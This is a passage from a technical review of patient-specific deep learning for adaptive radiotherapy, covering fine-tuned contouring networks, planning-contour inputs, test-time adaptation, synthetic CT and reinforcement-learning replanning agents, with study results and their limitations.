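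Cumulative tuning gave the best median, but its worst error was larger than that of tuning on fraction 1 alone. The worst errors came from one patient, in whom gas and faeces had pushed the tumour out of shape and the scans showed less contrast between tumour and background than at fraction 1. The cumulative model was off by 17.8 mm at fraction 2, 26.9 mm at fraction 3 and 13.2 mm at fraction 4. Before fraction 2 there is only one earlier scan, so both kinds of tuning learn from the same data. They differ at fraction 3. The model tuned on fraction 1 alone was never off by more than 17.8 mm in any session, so it must have been more accurate than the cumulative model at that fraction. The additional scan seems to have made this patient's contour worse at fraction 3, though one case doesn't show that this is common.

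The model tuned on fraction 1 alone failed differently, leaving out part of the tumour at fractions 4 and 5 in two patients whose rectal filling varied a lot. Leaving out tumour is more dangerous than drawing the contour too large, because the plan aims its dose at the contoured volume plus a margin.

Kensen and colleagues found that cumulative tuning did better from fraction 4 onwards than at fraction 2 (p = 0.014), but in their abstract they report the same p-value for a comparison with tuning on fraction 1. In either case, the gain comes late in a course of five sessions. The extra scans brought the typical contour closer to the reference, but the two kinds of tuning did not differ significantly in added path length, a measure of how much of the contour a clinician would have to redraw.

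### Changed filling in men with prostate cancer

Fransson and colleagues saw the same weakness in the rectum when they trained a separate network from scratch on each man's first treatment scan. They used 3 of their 17 patients to settle the design and tested on the other 14. For the rectum, the networks had a mean Dice of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for deformable registration, and their scores varied more from scan to scan. Both methods averaged 0.93 for the bladder, and registration did better on the CTV (0.95 versus 0.92).

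The researchers then plotted each score against how much the organ's volume had changed since the training scan. The CTV never changed by more than 15 ml, and its contours did not become less accurate as the change grew. Rectums changed by up to 110 ml and bladders by up to 350 ml, and accuracy varied widely for both. Kensen and colleagues cite this as evidence that changing rectal volume causes the variation. Fransson and colleagues wrote more cautiously that volume did not seem to be the only factor. The most conspicuous failures were holes in the rectum contour, where the network had mistaken bright areas inside the organ for background.

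Those networks were trained without a population model, but *Prior knowledge-aware deep learning auto-segmentation for MRI-guided radiotherapy* (Rädler, 2025) reports similar failures after population models were fine-tuned to each patient. This doctoral thesis reprints the abdominal study that Rädler published under the name Kawula, along with an earlier one on prostate cancer. In the prostate study, the group trained population models at one hospital and tuned them on the planning MRI of each of nine test patients at another. Average Dice for the rectum rose from 0.87 to 0.90, but in two of the nine men, whose rectums had been filled very differently on the planning day, tuning made the contours less accurate than the population model's.

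Bladder filling caused a related problem. The men had all arrived for planning with a reasonably full bladder, as instructed, but some came to treatment sessions with an empty one. Where the population model's accuracy varied from day to day, the tuned model's varied about as much.

For the CTV, which keeps its shape, tuning raised average Dice from 0.73 to 0.88 in men with intermediate- or high-risk cancer. The group therefore favoured patient-specific models for the target and, for organs at risk, a population model trained on more unusual anatomies. Their later abdominal study weakens the advice on organs at risk, because tuning helped most in the stomach, duodenum and bowel, which change volume a great deal. A likely reason is that the population model had performed poorly in the duodenum and bowel, so even imperfect information about the patient's anatomy improved the results.

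### Too few states of one body

The simplest explanation for these failures is a shortage of examples. Suppose that a patient's rectal volume on each day is an independent draw from the same range. After n earlier scans, the chance that today's volume is larger or smaller than on every one of them is

2 / (n + 1).

The chance that an organ's volume on the day falls outside the range of the earlier scans is 100% after one scan, 67% after two, 40% after four and 8% after 24. Networks can cope with anatomy moderately outside their examples, so most such days will not produce a failure. But anatomy varies in many ways besides volume, so something about the day is nearly always new. These figures suggest why extra scans help and why a five-session course is too short to remove the problem.

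Radiotherapy studies provide direct evidence for this mechanism. When Elmahdy and colleagues tuned the largest network they tested for 2,000 iterations, the average HD95 fell from 6.9 to 5.2 mm for the prostate but only from 13.9 to 13.5 mm for the rectum. They suggested that varying rectal filling was the reason. On CBCT, the tuned models of Wang and colleagues had an average HD95 of 27.5 mm for the rectum and 48.3 mm for the small bowel before any adjustment to the day's scan.

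Training on all earlier scans is the obvious remedy, and in the abdominal study in Rädler's thesis, the spread of the results supports it more strongly than the medians do. For the bowel, adding scans from four fractions to the planning scan lowered the median HD95 only modestly, but the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the results, shrank from 25 to 7 mm. The extra scans seem to have helped the bad sessions more than the typical ones, though they don't help in every bad session, as the rectal cancer patient with gas and faeces shows.

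Simulated deformations substitute for scans that do not exist yet. The best evidence for them comes from Smolders and colleagues, who found that accuracy stopped declining late in training once they altered the planning scan at random. Their test was mild, though, because each lung patient's nine later CTs were taken on only three days, three per day, and always while the patient held a deep breath.

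Rädler's group warped the planning MRI by up to 30 mm and saw no sign of overfitting in the ten prostate patients they used to choose their settings. The two men whose rectum contours got worse were among the nine test patients, whose scans were warped in the same way. So a training curve that shows no overfitting in one group does not rule out harm to a patient whose anatomy changes more. Warping also can't imitate every change in anatomy. It can enlarge a rectum full of stool, but it can't replace the stool with gas.

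### Learning how one image looks

A network recognises an organ by its brightness and texture as well as its shape, and it can overfit to any of them. If the rectum is dark on the only training scan, the network may learn to identify the rectum partly by its darkness. The holes that Fransson and colleagues found are the clearest evidence of this in radiotherapy. They had varied the contrast and added noise during training, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the overfitting.

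They first trained the network on each man's planning MRI, which came from a different scanner with different settings, and the results on the daily scans were unsatisfactory. They then trained it on the scan from the first treatment session instead, so they could not use the network at that session.

There is less evidence for fine-tuned networks, because the starting network has already seen images from many patients. The rectal cancer patient with gas and faeces had both a misshapen tumour and poor contrast, so either could have misled the model. Wang and colleagues tuned their models on planning CTs for use on CBCT, and simulated artefacts and altered the brightness of the training images to prepare the network for the change. They did not report how the models performed without these alterations.

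In the abdominal study, Rädler's group altered the training images in fewer ways during patient-specific tuning than in population training. They dropped simulated motion artefacts and blur, which took the most computing time, and kept only warps, other changes of position and size, and random noise. Earlier tests had shown that the spatial changes mattered most. This is sensible when models must be retrained every day, but average scores would not show whether it makes a model less reliable on the occasional day when the image itself looks odd.

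Stopping training early is another safeguard because it gives the network less chance to memorise a scan. Kensen and colleagues stopped after five epochs because further training barely changed the loss in ten patients set aside for choosing settings. A limit chosen for a group of patients may still be wrong for an individual, as the lung patients in the Smolders study showed. None of these research groups compared short and long training on days of unusual anatomy, when stopping early should matter most.

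### Forgetting what other patients taught

Fine-tuning can also erase some of what the population model knew. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), a paper on machine learning in general, defines forgetting as

L_old(p_T) − L_old(p_0),

where L_old is the loss on what the network learned originally, p_0 is the network before tuning and p_T is the network after T training steps. The paper derives a limit on the forgetting at each step, which depends on the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current training loss. The risk is therefore greatest while the new data still fit the network badly. Its remedy is to keep the learning rate low while the loss is high and raise it as the loss falls. Rädler's group did roughly the opposite in the abdomen, starting at a learning rate of 0.0001 and ending at a tenth of that. Whether the order matters for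 contouring is unknown.

When a model is used for only one patient, forgetting what it learned from other people's scans matters only if this patient later develops something those scans showed. A population model may have been trained on dozens of scans showing a gas-filled rectum. If tuning it on one scan without gas weakens what it learned from them, the model is less able to handle a day when the patient has gas.

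Outside radiotherapy, *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026) measured forgetting in networks that learned to outline structures on one set of gynaecological MRI scans and then on another. Retraining a limited part of the network produced a forgetting score of 0.059. Retraining a broader part produced 0.638, although the weights changed by almost the same amount overall. The broader retraining also gave better results on the second set, with a Dice score of 0.243 against 0.099, though both scores were poor. This analysis was exploratory, and switching datasets is a much larger change than moving to one more patient. Still, tuning every layer, which gave the best accuracy in the radiotherapy comparisons, may also cause more forgetting. Those comparisons could have missed it because they averaged over mostly ordinary days.

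Direct evidence of forgetting in patient-specific contouring is hard to find, because researchers test a tuned model on the same patient's later scans, not on other patients' scans. Forgetting might explain why the two men's rectum contours got worse after tuning, but a model that stays too close to the planning shape would produce the same result without forgetting anything. Forgetting is unlikely to explain the rectal cancer patient's worst session, because the population model drew nothing that day and so had no useful ability to lose.

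The evidence is stronger that training on other patients first helps protect a model from failure. In the abdominal study, the oncologist judged 18% of the contours from networks trained on one patient alone to be unusable, compared with none from the fine-tuned networks. The network in the Smolders study had learned the organs at risk from other patients, but not the tumours, and its one severe failure was in a tumour.

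Keeping population data in the loss function during tuning would be the most direct protection. Chun and colleagues proposed a formula with a term for this, but they trained on the population first and the patient afterwards, so their results do not test it. The supporting evidence comes from a distant field, wireless receivers. In the study *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (2026), training on old and new locations together caused no measurable loss of sensitivity at the old ones, while tuning on the new location alone reduced it by up to 0.11 decibels. That reduction was small compared with the tuned receiver's remaining advantage of about 0.4 decibels over one trained only on simulations.

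In contouring, the two terms would be hard to balance. Clark and colleagues got little benefit from mixing a patient's earlier scan into a large training set, so the patient's term would need a heavy weight. The hospital would also need the population's scans, which it may not have if it bought the model from a company.

### Changes that do not reverse

Some changes in anatomy, such as gas, are temporary, while others, such as weight loss and tumour shrinkage, tend to continue through the course of treatment. The two kinds of change call for different training data. If bladder filling only fluctuates from day to day, all the earlier scans are equally good guides to the next one, and the model should learn from all of them. If a tumour is shrinking, the most recent scan is the best guide and the planning scan may be misleading. Patients often have both kinds of change at once, in different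 organs.

This reasoning is mostly inference, because few studies have tested it. For example, it is unclear whether updating the model partway through the course would have corrected the contour of the lung tumour that changed shape in the Smolders study. The gain that Chun and colleagues reported is more encouraging, since they tested on replanning CTs, which hospitals usually take because the anatomy has changed. But that result was for a single organ at risk in the head region, not a tumour.

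Most of the other evidence comes from courses of five to seven fractions, which leave little time for a tumour to shrink. The women in the Wang study had much longer courses, but the researchers did not separate gradual change from daily filling.

A change in the scanner can have the same effect as a lasting change in the patient. A software upgrade or a new imaging setting could make every later scan look different, and a model tuned to the earlier scans might lose accuracy from one session to the next. None of these groups tested such a change during a patient's course of treatment. Fransson and colleagues failed to transfer a network from one scanner to another, which makes the risk plausible, at least for networks without population training. Wang and colleagues collected their scans before Varian introduced HyperSight, and they acknowledge that their method may need re-evaluation on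 the newer images. Retraining on the first scan after the change should help from the next session onwards, but at the first session the clinician would have to correct the old model's contours by hand.

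## Using the patient's anatomy without retraining on approved contours

Fine-tuning stores a patient's anatomy in the network's weights, so the hospital has to check a new model for every patient. Two alternatives avoid retraining between sessions. One keeps the weights fixed and gives the network the patient's planning contour as an extra input each time it runs. The other, test-time adaptation, adjusts the weights during the session, using the new scan before anyone has contoured it. The main studies of both methods used stored scans, so any time savings they report are estimates.

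### The planning contour as an input

A population model and a fine-tuned model both compute the day's contour from the day's scan x alone, as f_θ(x), where θ denotes the network's weights. A network that also takes the planning contour s₀ as input computes f_θ(x, s₀).

The software turns s₀ into a second image, with ones inside the contour and zeros outside, and lines it up with the day's scan by shifting and rotating it. During training, the network receives many such pairs and learns how far the day's contour usually departs from the planning contour. It is then used for a new patient without retraining, so only its inputs change.

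Kolenbrander, Kuijer and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of deep learning-based segmentation and registration using pre-treatment contours*, compared this method with fine-tuning in 104 people with rectal cancer, each treated in five fractions on an MR-linac in Utrecht. The target was the mesorectal CTV, which covers the fatty tissue around the rectum. They used 68 patients for training, 14 for choosing settings and 22 for testing. The median maximum Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap between two surfaces and is stricter than HD95, fell from 17.5 mm without the planning contour to 9.3 mm with it. Fine-tuning a separate model on each test patient's planning MRI worked about as well (p > 0.8 on every measure). A radiation oncologist, unaware of how the contours were made, accepted nine out of ten from the extra-input network without clinically important changes.

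Kolenbrander and colleagues left out two further test patients because the CTV that doctors drew during treatment did not match the one they had drawn at planning. The results therefore apply to patients whose doctors kept to their original decision about the target. When doctors change the target, a model given an extra input and a fine-tuned model are both likely to reproduce the old decision.

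De Benetti, Delopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing patient-specific deep learning based segmentation*, trained an extra-input network for the abdomen on 46 patients and tested it on 23. Median Dice over eight organs was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a population model. They worked at the same hospital as Kawula and colleagues, so they could compare their method with Kawula's on 19 patients at the fifth fraction. Models fine-tuned on the planning scan and four fractions scored about 0.02 higher than the extra-input network for most organs and 0.06 higher for the duodenum.

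That comparison favours fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models were trained on five contoured scans of each patient, while the extra-input network received only the planning contour. Kawula's models tuned on the planning scan alone are a fairer comparison. They scored 0.75 for the bowel and 0.83 for the spinal canal, while De Benetti's network scored 0.82 and 0.88 over all its test sessions. Part of that difference arises because De Benetti's population model was also better for both organs. Still, much of fine-tuning's advantage in the abdomen may come from the additional scans rather than from changing the weights.

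Kensen and colleagues found fine-tuning clearly better for rectal tumours, but they had only 29 training patients, perhaps too few for a network to learn how to use an earlier contour. Simulated anatomy may help when patients are scarce. In *Conditional organs-of-interest segmentation with plausible inter-fraction variation simulation*, Shojaei, Eiben and colleagues (2026) had 26 training scans from five people with pancreatic cancer. They made more by moving, stretching, shrinking and rotating each organ at random within set limits. Their network received an earlier scan, the contour of one organ on that scan, and the new scan. In seven other patients, including some with large cysts or a single kidney, it reached an average Dice score of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for registration. Two oncologists needed just under six minutes on average to correct the contours of all nine organs. Shojaei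 and colleagues did not compare their network with fine-tuned models.

The planning contour also helps when a network is used at another hospital, where doctors may define the CTV differently. Ferreira Silvério, van den Wollenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating patient-specific prior clinical knowledge to improve clinical target volume auto-segmentation generalisability*, tested this for the mesorectal CTV at three centres. They combined each patient's planning contour with information on how the CTV usually deforms between sessions to make a map that guides the network. They trained one network with these maps and one without, using scans from their own centre. The network with maps was more accurate at both outside centres (p < 0.01). At one of those centres, they also trained a network from scratch on local scans, without maps, and found no significant difference between it and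 the imported network with maps. A hospital could therefore use a network from elsewhere without retraining it, because the planning contours show how its own doctors define the CTV.

### When the old contour misleads

A planning contour is most useful when the anatomy has changed little. Kolenbrander and colleagues altered their test scans by adding noise, changing the contrast, shifting the planning contour relative to the day's scan, and simulating a fuller or emptier rectum. The fine-tuned models were the most robust to every alteration. With a rectum 30% emptier, the network that took the planning contour as an extra input saw its median Dice score fall from 0.94 to 0.91, slightly below that of the hospital's registration software. When the simulated rectum was at its emptiest or fullest, the network did worse with the planning contour than without it.

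A likely reason is that the planning contour was nearly always close to the correct answer in the training data, so the network learned to stay near it. A fine-tuned model's weights reflect the planning anatomy, but its only input is the day's scan, not the old contour. This explanation fits the results, although the rectal changes were simulated. In Rädler's prostate study, two men whose rectal filling had really changed had worse rectum contours after fine-tuning.

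Despite these results, Kolenbrander and colleagues judged fine-tuning infeasible in the clinic because it takes too many resources. Computing time alone hardly supports that judgement, since the training can run between two sessions. Shojaei and colleagues make a stronger objection, that patient-specific training needs expert oversight. A hospital with hundreds of patients a year would have hundreds of models to look after.

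Poor alignment can reduce accuracy as much as changed anatomy. When De Benetti and colleagues did not align the planning contour with the new scan, their model's Dice score fell from 0.86 to 0.63, compared with 0.81 for the population model. The first layers of their network combine the scan and contour voxel by voxel, so a misplaced contour affects every later layer. They also built a version that processes the scan and contour in separate branches and combines them later. It scored 0.85 with good alignment, slightly below the simpler network, but still scored 0.80 without alignment.

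Tumours that shrink are a harder test. *Overview of the Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation* (Wahid et al., 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which teams outlined throat tumours and affected lymph nodes on mid-treatment MRI scans. Teams had data from 150 patients for training, and the organisers tested the entries on 50 others. Teams could also use each patient's scan and contours from before treatment. The table gives the aggregated Dice score, which pools the overlap for all patients into one number.

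| Method | Main tumour | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Old contour, unchanged after alignment | 0.460 | 0.743 |
| Standard network, mid-treatment scan only | 0.422 | 0.844 |
| Winning entry, with the old contour as an input | 0.607 | 0.859 |
| Agreement between clinicians | 0.600 | 0.828 |

For the main tumour, copying the old contour worked better than using a network that did not receive it. The winning entry did much better than either, so it must have combined the old contour with information from the new scan. But the old contour does not account for the whole gain, because one team that appears to have used only the mid-treatment scans scored 0.526 for the main tumour with a more elaborate network. Another team found that the earlier scan did not help without its contour, which suggests that the useful information was the doctors' decision about what counted as tumour.

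The winning team also deleted any predicted tumour that did not overlap the old contour. This removes false alarms, but it would also remove a new tumour deposit that the network had outlined correctly. *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent* (2026) describes a gentler rule for a network that covers several parts of the body. The software warps the old target contour to the new scan and adds it to the network's raw scores before the final decision. The network's scores can still outweigh the added contour, but it biases the result towards the old target at every session, including those where the tumour has shrunk.

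### Remembering earlier sessions with fixed weights

By the tenth fraction, a patient has nine scans from earlier sessions, and the planning contour contains no information from them. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalising Deformable Image Registration with Clinical Context and Deformation History*, built a registration network that uses these scans without retraining. It also receives the planning contours, the planned dose and a short text about the diagnosis and treatment. The software summarises each earlier registration in 137 numbers, of which 128 describe the image, four describe how far and how smoothly the tissue moved, and five describe how well the two scans matched. A small second network processes these summaries in date order and uses them to rescale the registration network's intermediate results, while the weights stay the same for every patient.

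Jiang and colleagues used CT scans from 3,473 patients. Where clinicians had contoured both scans, average Dice for the CTV was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the best competing network. Most of the improvement seems to come from the planning information, which raised the score on a measure of how well organ regions matched in brightness from 84.4% to 94.9%. The history added another 1.6 percentage points in patients with one earlier scan and 3.5 in those with 17. The researchers reported the separate effect of the history only for image matching, not for contours, and did not compare the method with fine-tuning.

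They acknowledge that an error in an early registration could affect later ones through the stored summaries, even though the network's weights are fixed. They also say they have not tested how well the network handles such errors.

### Adjusting the weights on the couch

Wang and colleagues tried test-time adaptation on the stored scans of their 20 women with cervical or endometrial cancer, starting from the networks they had tuned on each woman's planning CT. At each session, the software lines up the new CBCT with the previous scan and trains the network for 500 iterations. The training uses both the previous scan, which has approved contours, and the new one, which has none. At the first session, the planning CT takes the place of the previous scan. The loss is

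L = L_seg + 0.5 × L_cons

The segmentation term L_seg measures the mismatch between the network's output on the previous scan, p_prev, and the approved contours on that scan. It adds 1 minus the Dice score to the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The consistency term L_cons compares p_prev with the output on the new scan, p_cur:

L_cons = −log[ exp(p_cur) / (exp(p_cur) + exp(p_prev)) ]

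Wang and colleagues reason that anatomy changes little from one session to the next, so the two outputs should be similar. The table gives average results with and without adaptation. The results for the vaginal and lymph node CTVs come from the ten women treated after surgery, and those for the uterine CTV come from the ten treated without surgery.

| Structure | Dice without → with | HD95 in mm, without → with |
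|---|---|---|
| Vaginal CTV | 0.86 → 0.89 | 15.6 → 12.5 |
| Lymph node CTV | 0.80 → 0.84 | 15.7 → 13.2 |
| Uterine CTV | 0.76 → 0.79 | 15.8 → 14.7 |
| Bladder | 0.92 → 0.93 | 13.9 → 10.9 |
| Rectum | 0.82 → 0.84 | 27.5 → 24.9 |
| Small bowel | 0.76 → 0.81 | 48.3 → 40.3 |
| Femoral heads | 0.93 → 0.92 | 7.6 → 6.3 |

Contours improved for most structures, most of all for the small bowel, where they were still often 4 cm off in places. These gains can't all be credited to the new scan, because the adapted model had also undergone ordinary fine-tuning on the previous session's CBCT and its approved contours, while the model without adaptation had learned only from the planning CT. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a model tuned on the previous scan without the consistency term, so we can't tell how much the new scan adds.

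Two senior oncologists then corrected the contours. For women treated after surgery, getting from the first contours to approved ones took an average of 416 seconds with the adapted model, compared with 665 in the usual workflow. For the others, it took 398 seconds instead of 626. Adaptation takes 29 seconds, and the savings of about 250 and 230 seconds are several times that. Times also varied less with the adapted model, which would make sessions easier to schedule. However, the oncologists used different software for the two workflows and knew that their corrections to the model's contours would not affect anyone's treatment, so Wang and colleagues call the savings an upper bound.

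### A penalty on real change

If a woman's bladder is much fuller than the day before, the correct contour differs from the previous one. A term that rewards similarity to the previous contour could then lead the network to draw the wrong one.

The effect of this term depends on whether the software applies the formula only to the probability that a voxel belongs to the bladder or also to the probability that it belongs to the background. The published formula leaves this open. If the software uses only the bladder probability, a voxel with the same label on both days gets a penalty of 0.69, one that changes from background to bladder gets 0.31, and one that changes from bladder to background gets 1.31. The term would then favour a growing bladder over a shrinking one instead of rewarding similarity. If the software applies the formula to both probabilities and adds the results, an unchanged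 voxel gets a penalty of 1.39 and a change in either direction gets 1.63. This second reading fits the term's stated purpose better.

On the second reading, every voxel that correctly changes its label adds 0.12 to the loss, after weighting by 0.5. This penalty is small, and the network can still recognise a full bladder from what it learned earlier. But the loss doesn't reward the network for segmenting a real change correctly, because the segmentation term uses only the previous scan.

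Wang and colleagues write that the term lets the model follow real shifts in anatomy, but they did not test this separately. They reported averages over all sessions and did not break the results down by how much the anatomy had changed. Bladder and bowel contours improved on average, so the term evidently did not stop the model from following ordinary daily changes. Chance could explain the gain for the uterine CTV, which moves as the bladder fills (p = 0.10 for Dice). A direct test would compare the adapted and unadapted models on the days when bladder or rectal volume had changed most, and the existing 530 scans may be enough for it.

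Test-time adaptation can make many cases worse without lowering the average score. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, a separate group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted a network to 230 heart MRI scans from an unfamiliar make of scanner. They used a different loss and no earlier scans of the patient, and reset the weights before each case. Average Dice did not change, but 58.7% of cases got worse.

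They then added a rule for undoing the adaptation. After one training step, the software compares the adapted contour with the original and goes back to the original if the two differ too much. For other kinds of scan, the rule instead counts the separate patches where the contours differ, since many scattered changes suggest that the adaptation has gone wrong. On the heart scans, the rule undid the adaptation in 130 cases, and the share of cases made worse fell to 20.0%. Much of that improvement came from adapting fewer cases, since undoing 130 at random would have lowered the share to about 26%. Of the 100 cases that stayed adapted, 46 still got worse. On 93 prostate scans, where adaptation helped on average, the rule removed nearly all of the benefit. Dice was 0.738 without adaptation, 0.753 with two steps of adaptation and 0.739 with the rule.

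### What staff can check before the contour appears

A network with fixed weights is the easiest to test. A hospital can run it on hundreds of past patients, including unusual ones, and then use the same weights on new patients, which also matters to regulators. The planning contour differs for each patient, but staff can see it laid over the day's scan and notice a failed alignment. If the alignment fails, the software can switch to a population model that needs no earlier contour. It could also run both networks at every session and warn the clinician when they disagree, since the old contour may be misleading that day. Kolenbrander and colleagues did not test such a warning, but their results on extreme rectal filling suggest that it could work.

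Fine-tuning between sessions changes the model's weights, but a physicist has hours to examine the new model. If training crashes or the new model looks worse, the hospital can keep the previous one. Testing the new model is difficult because the patient has few contoured scans. Before the second fraction there are only two, and the new model has usually trained on one or both, so good results on them are weak evidence that it will do well on the next scan.

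Test-time adaptation leaves no time for anyone to examine the adapted model. If the computation crashes or takes too long, the software can use the unadapted model, which delays the patient by perhaps half a minute. A silent failure is more dangerous, because training can finish normally and lower the loss while making the contour worse, and there is no approved contour of the new scan to compare it with. Software could show the clinician the contours from before and after adaptation, or undo large changes automatically, but large changes may be correct when the anatomy is unusual.

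The harm from a bad set of weights also depends on where the next session's adaptation starts. If the software returns to the model tuned on the planning CT, the bad weights last only one session, but if it continues from the last adapted model, errors can build up over 25 or more fractions. Wang and colleagues do not make clear which they did.

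## Patient-specific models for synthetic CT, dose and replanning

After a clinician approves the contours, software still has to estimate tissue densities, optimise a plan and calculate its dose. Researchers have also tried to tailor several of these steps to individual patients. Errors in these steps are often harder to see than contouring errors, which a clinician can check for by laying the contour over the scan.

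| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Can a clinician see an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic CT | The day's MRI or CBCT | A CT-like image | Invented anatomy, sometimes; wrong densities, rarely |
| Replanning | The dose each contoured structure gets from a trial plan | New priorities for the optimiser | A poor plan, yes; a better plan that the software missed, no |
| Forecasting anatomy | The planning CT and changes seen in earlier patients | Predicted CTs, contours, margins and plans | A bad forecast, yes, once the day's scan exists; a margin that is too small, no |
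| Dose calculation | A CT and the beam shapes | The dose in every voxel | Rarely, without a second calculation |

The main studies of patient-specific methods each tested them on stored scans from three to ten patients, and no clinic used the results to treat anyone.

### Estimating density from an MRI or CBCT

X-rays lose energy in the body mainly by colliding with electrons, so calculating dose requires the tissue's electron density. A CT scanner measures how strongly tissue weakens X-rays and expresses this in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. A calibration table converts these values into electron densities. MRI intensities can't be converted this way, because bone and air both look dark on most MRI scans. On CBCT, artefacts distort the HU values, and *Few‐shot CBCT‐based synthetic CT generation with denoising diffusion probabilistic model* notes that staff can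 overwrite the affected regions by hand.

A synthetic CT network estimates the HU value of every voxel from the MRI or CBCT. The usual score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |CT_i − sCT_i|,

where N is the number of voxels inside the body, CT_i is the value of voxel i on a real CT and sCT_i is the network's estimate.

Chun and colleagues trained a network to generate synthetic CT from MRI, using paired MRI and CT scans from 52 patients. This training took 21 hours. For each of three other patients, they then tuned the network on 50 warped copies of the planning scans and tested it on the MRI from the third fraction. Tuning reduced the mean error from 68 to 22 HU. It took about three hours per patient, compared with 20 seconds for their contouring model, so it would have to run between sessions.

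They called this a proof of concept and did not calculate doses. They also did not explain where the reference CT for the third fraction came from. If it was the planning CT warped to match the new MRI, which is a common solution, it contained the same densities the network had just trained on. A network that had memorised those densities would then score well.

The population model's 68 HU was respectable. In *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy*, Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues (2026) report on a competition that used scans from 2,362 patients at five European centres. The best general method had a mean error of 64.8 HU from MRI and 48.3 HU from CBCT. For X-ray plans, doses calculated on the best entries' synthetic CTs matched those calculated on a real CT at more than 98% of points, allowing differences of roughly 2% in dose or 2 mm in position. For protons, only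 about 85% of points matched from MRI and 89% from CBCT, because a proton's stopping depth depends on all the tissue it passes through.

Reducing the error from 68 to 22 HU may therefore change an X-ray plan very little, but it could improve proton therapy more. The benefit is hard to estimate, since Rogowski and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between image scores and dose accuracy.

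Looking at the image is not a reliable check either. In a test in *One-for-All Adaptive Radiotherapy Planning Agent*, synthetic CTs from two rival networks scored about as well on visual measures as those from the agent's own network, but tumour dose errors were roughly 7 to 12 Gy with the rivals and about 1 Gy with the agent. The rivals may have been unusually weak, given how well the competition entries did with X-rays, but this did not show in their images. *Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds* (2025) adds that networks can invent anatomy. A clinician comparing the synthetic CT with the day's scan might notice an invented gas pocket, but a slightly wrong density throughout the pelvis would look normal.

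Researchers working on lung cancer have since fine-tuned a general synthetic CT model after every fraction, using that day's CBCT and the planning CT warped to match it. Clinicians don't have to draw anything, so updates take little work. However, the model also learns any errors in the warping.

Some of the benefit of patient-specific tuning may come from adapting the model to the scanner rather than to the patient. In *TotalSynth*, Boussot, Hémon and colleagues (2026) tested a general model on MRI scans from an outside dataset. Fine-tuning it on that dataset, without making a separate model for each patient, reduced its error from 100.9 to 62.2 HU. A fair test of patient-specific tuning would start from a model already adapted to the hospital's scanner.

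Better scanners may make synthetic CT less necessary. *Comparison of cone beam computed tomography postprocessing methods* (2025) found an advanced CBCT system accurate enough to calculate proton dose for prostate cancer directly on its scans, though differences were larger in patients whose body shape did not match the calibration. A network can also calculate proton dose directly from CBCT, as in *Neural Network-Driven Direct CBCT-Based Dose Calculation for Head-and-Neck Proton Treatment Planning* (2025). This saves a step but leaves staff without an intermediate image to inspect. In *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) still considered the reliability of deep learning methods uncertain, both for calculating an individual patient's dose and for routine use.

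Chun and colleagues also tuned a network to sharpen the quick, low-resolution MRI scans that a machine can take during treatment. For each of four patients, they trained it on scans taken while the patient breathed in and tested it on scans taken while the patient breathed out. Average error fell by 40%. Collecting the training scans takes about 20 seconds and tuning took 93 seconds, so staff could do both while the patient is on the couch, but they would then have no time to check whether a newly sharp edge matches the patient's anatomy.

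### Training an agent to replan for one patient

Planning software turns contours and densities into a plan by solving an optimisation problem. For proton therapy, a simplified version is to find the beam strengths x that minimise

Σ ω_m ‖D_m x − d_m‖² + Σ ω_k ‖D_k x‖², with no strength below zero.

The first sum runs over the targets. D_m x is the dose that the beams give to each voxel of target m, and d_m is the prescribed dose. The second sum runs over the organs at risk, where D_k x is the dose to organ k and ideally would be zero. The weights ω_m and ω_k set the priority of each structure. The first solution rarely meets every clinical goal, so a human planner changes the priorities and solves the problem again until the plan is good enough.

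Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning*, trained a separate software agent to replan treatment for each of eight patients with head and neck cancer. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The agent's input is the dose to each of three targets and 12 organs at risk, and its action is one of 22 small changes to the optimiser's priorities. The optimiser then makes a new plan, and the reward is the change in a plan quality score with a maximum of 150 points. Each agent trained for 100 attempts, with up to 15 changes per attempt.

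Each agent learned from one patient's planning CT and two altered versions, one with the targets expanded by 2 mm and one with them shrunk by 3 mm. The researchers compared two training methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much each change would eventually add to the score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly learns the probability with which the agent should choose each change, and limits how far one update can alter the agent's behaviour. For comparison, they trained population versions on the planning CTs of ten other patients. They tested all the agents on stored replanning CTs, which doctors had contoured by hand. The table gives average scores.

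| How the priorities were chosen | First replanning CT, 8 patients | Second replanning CT, 5 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 120.8 | not reported |
| Human planner | 136.3 | not reported |
| Population DQN | 134.5 | 127.8 |
| Patient-specific DQN | 139.6 | 138.4 |
| Population PPO | 139.2 | 134.5 |
| Patient-specific PPO | 141.5 | 139.2 |

The gap of almost 11 points between the DQN versions on the second scan comes mostly from two patients, whose scores rose from 115.3 to 140.6 and from 119.9 to 139.4. For another patient, the population version scored higher. The gap between the PPO versions was less than half as large, and population agents trained on more than ten patients might narrow it further.

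Patient-specific PPO outscored the human planner in all eight patients, but the agents had trained on the same score that the researchers used to judge the plans. A higher-scoring plan can also involve a trade-off that an oncologist would want to decide. In one patient, the agent cut the mean dose to a salivary gland from 67.3 to 37.6 Gy, but the share of the lowest-dose target that received its full prescription fell from 99.1% to 97.5%, just under the goal of 98%. In another, the PPO plan scored seven points more than the human's even though it raised the highest dose to the spinal cord from 37.6 to 40.6 Gy, further above the goal of 30 Gy.

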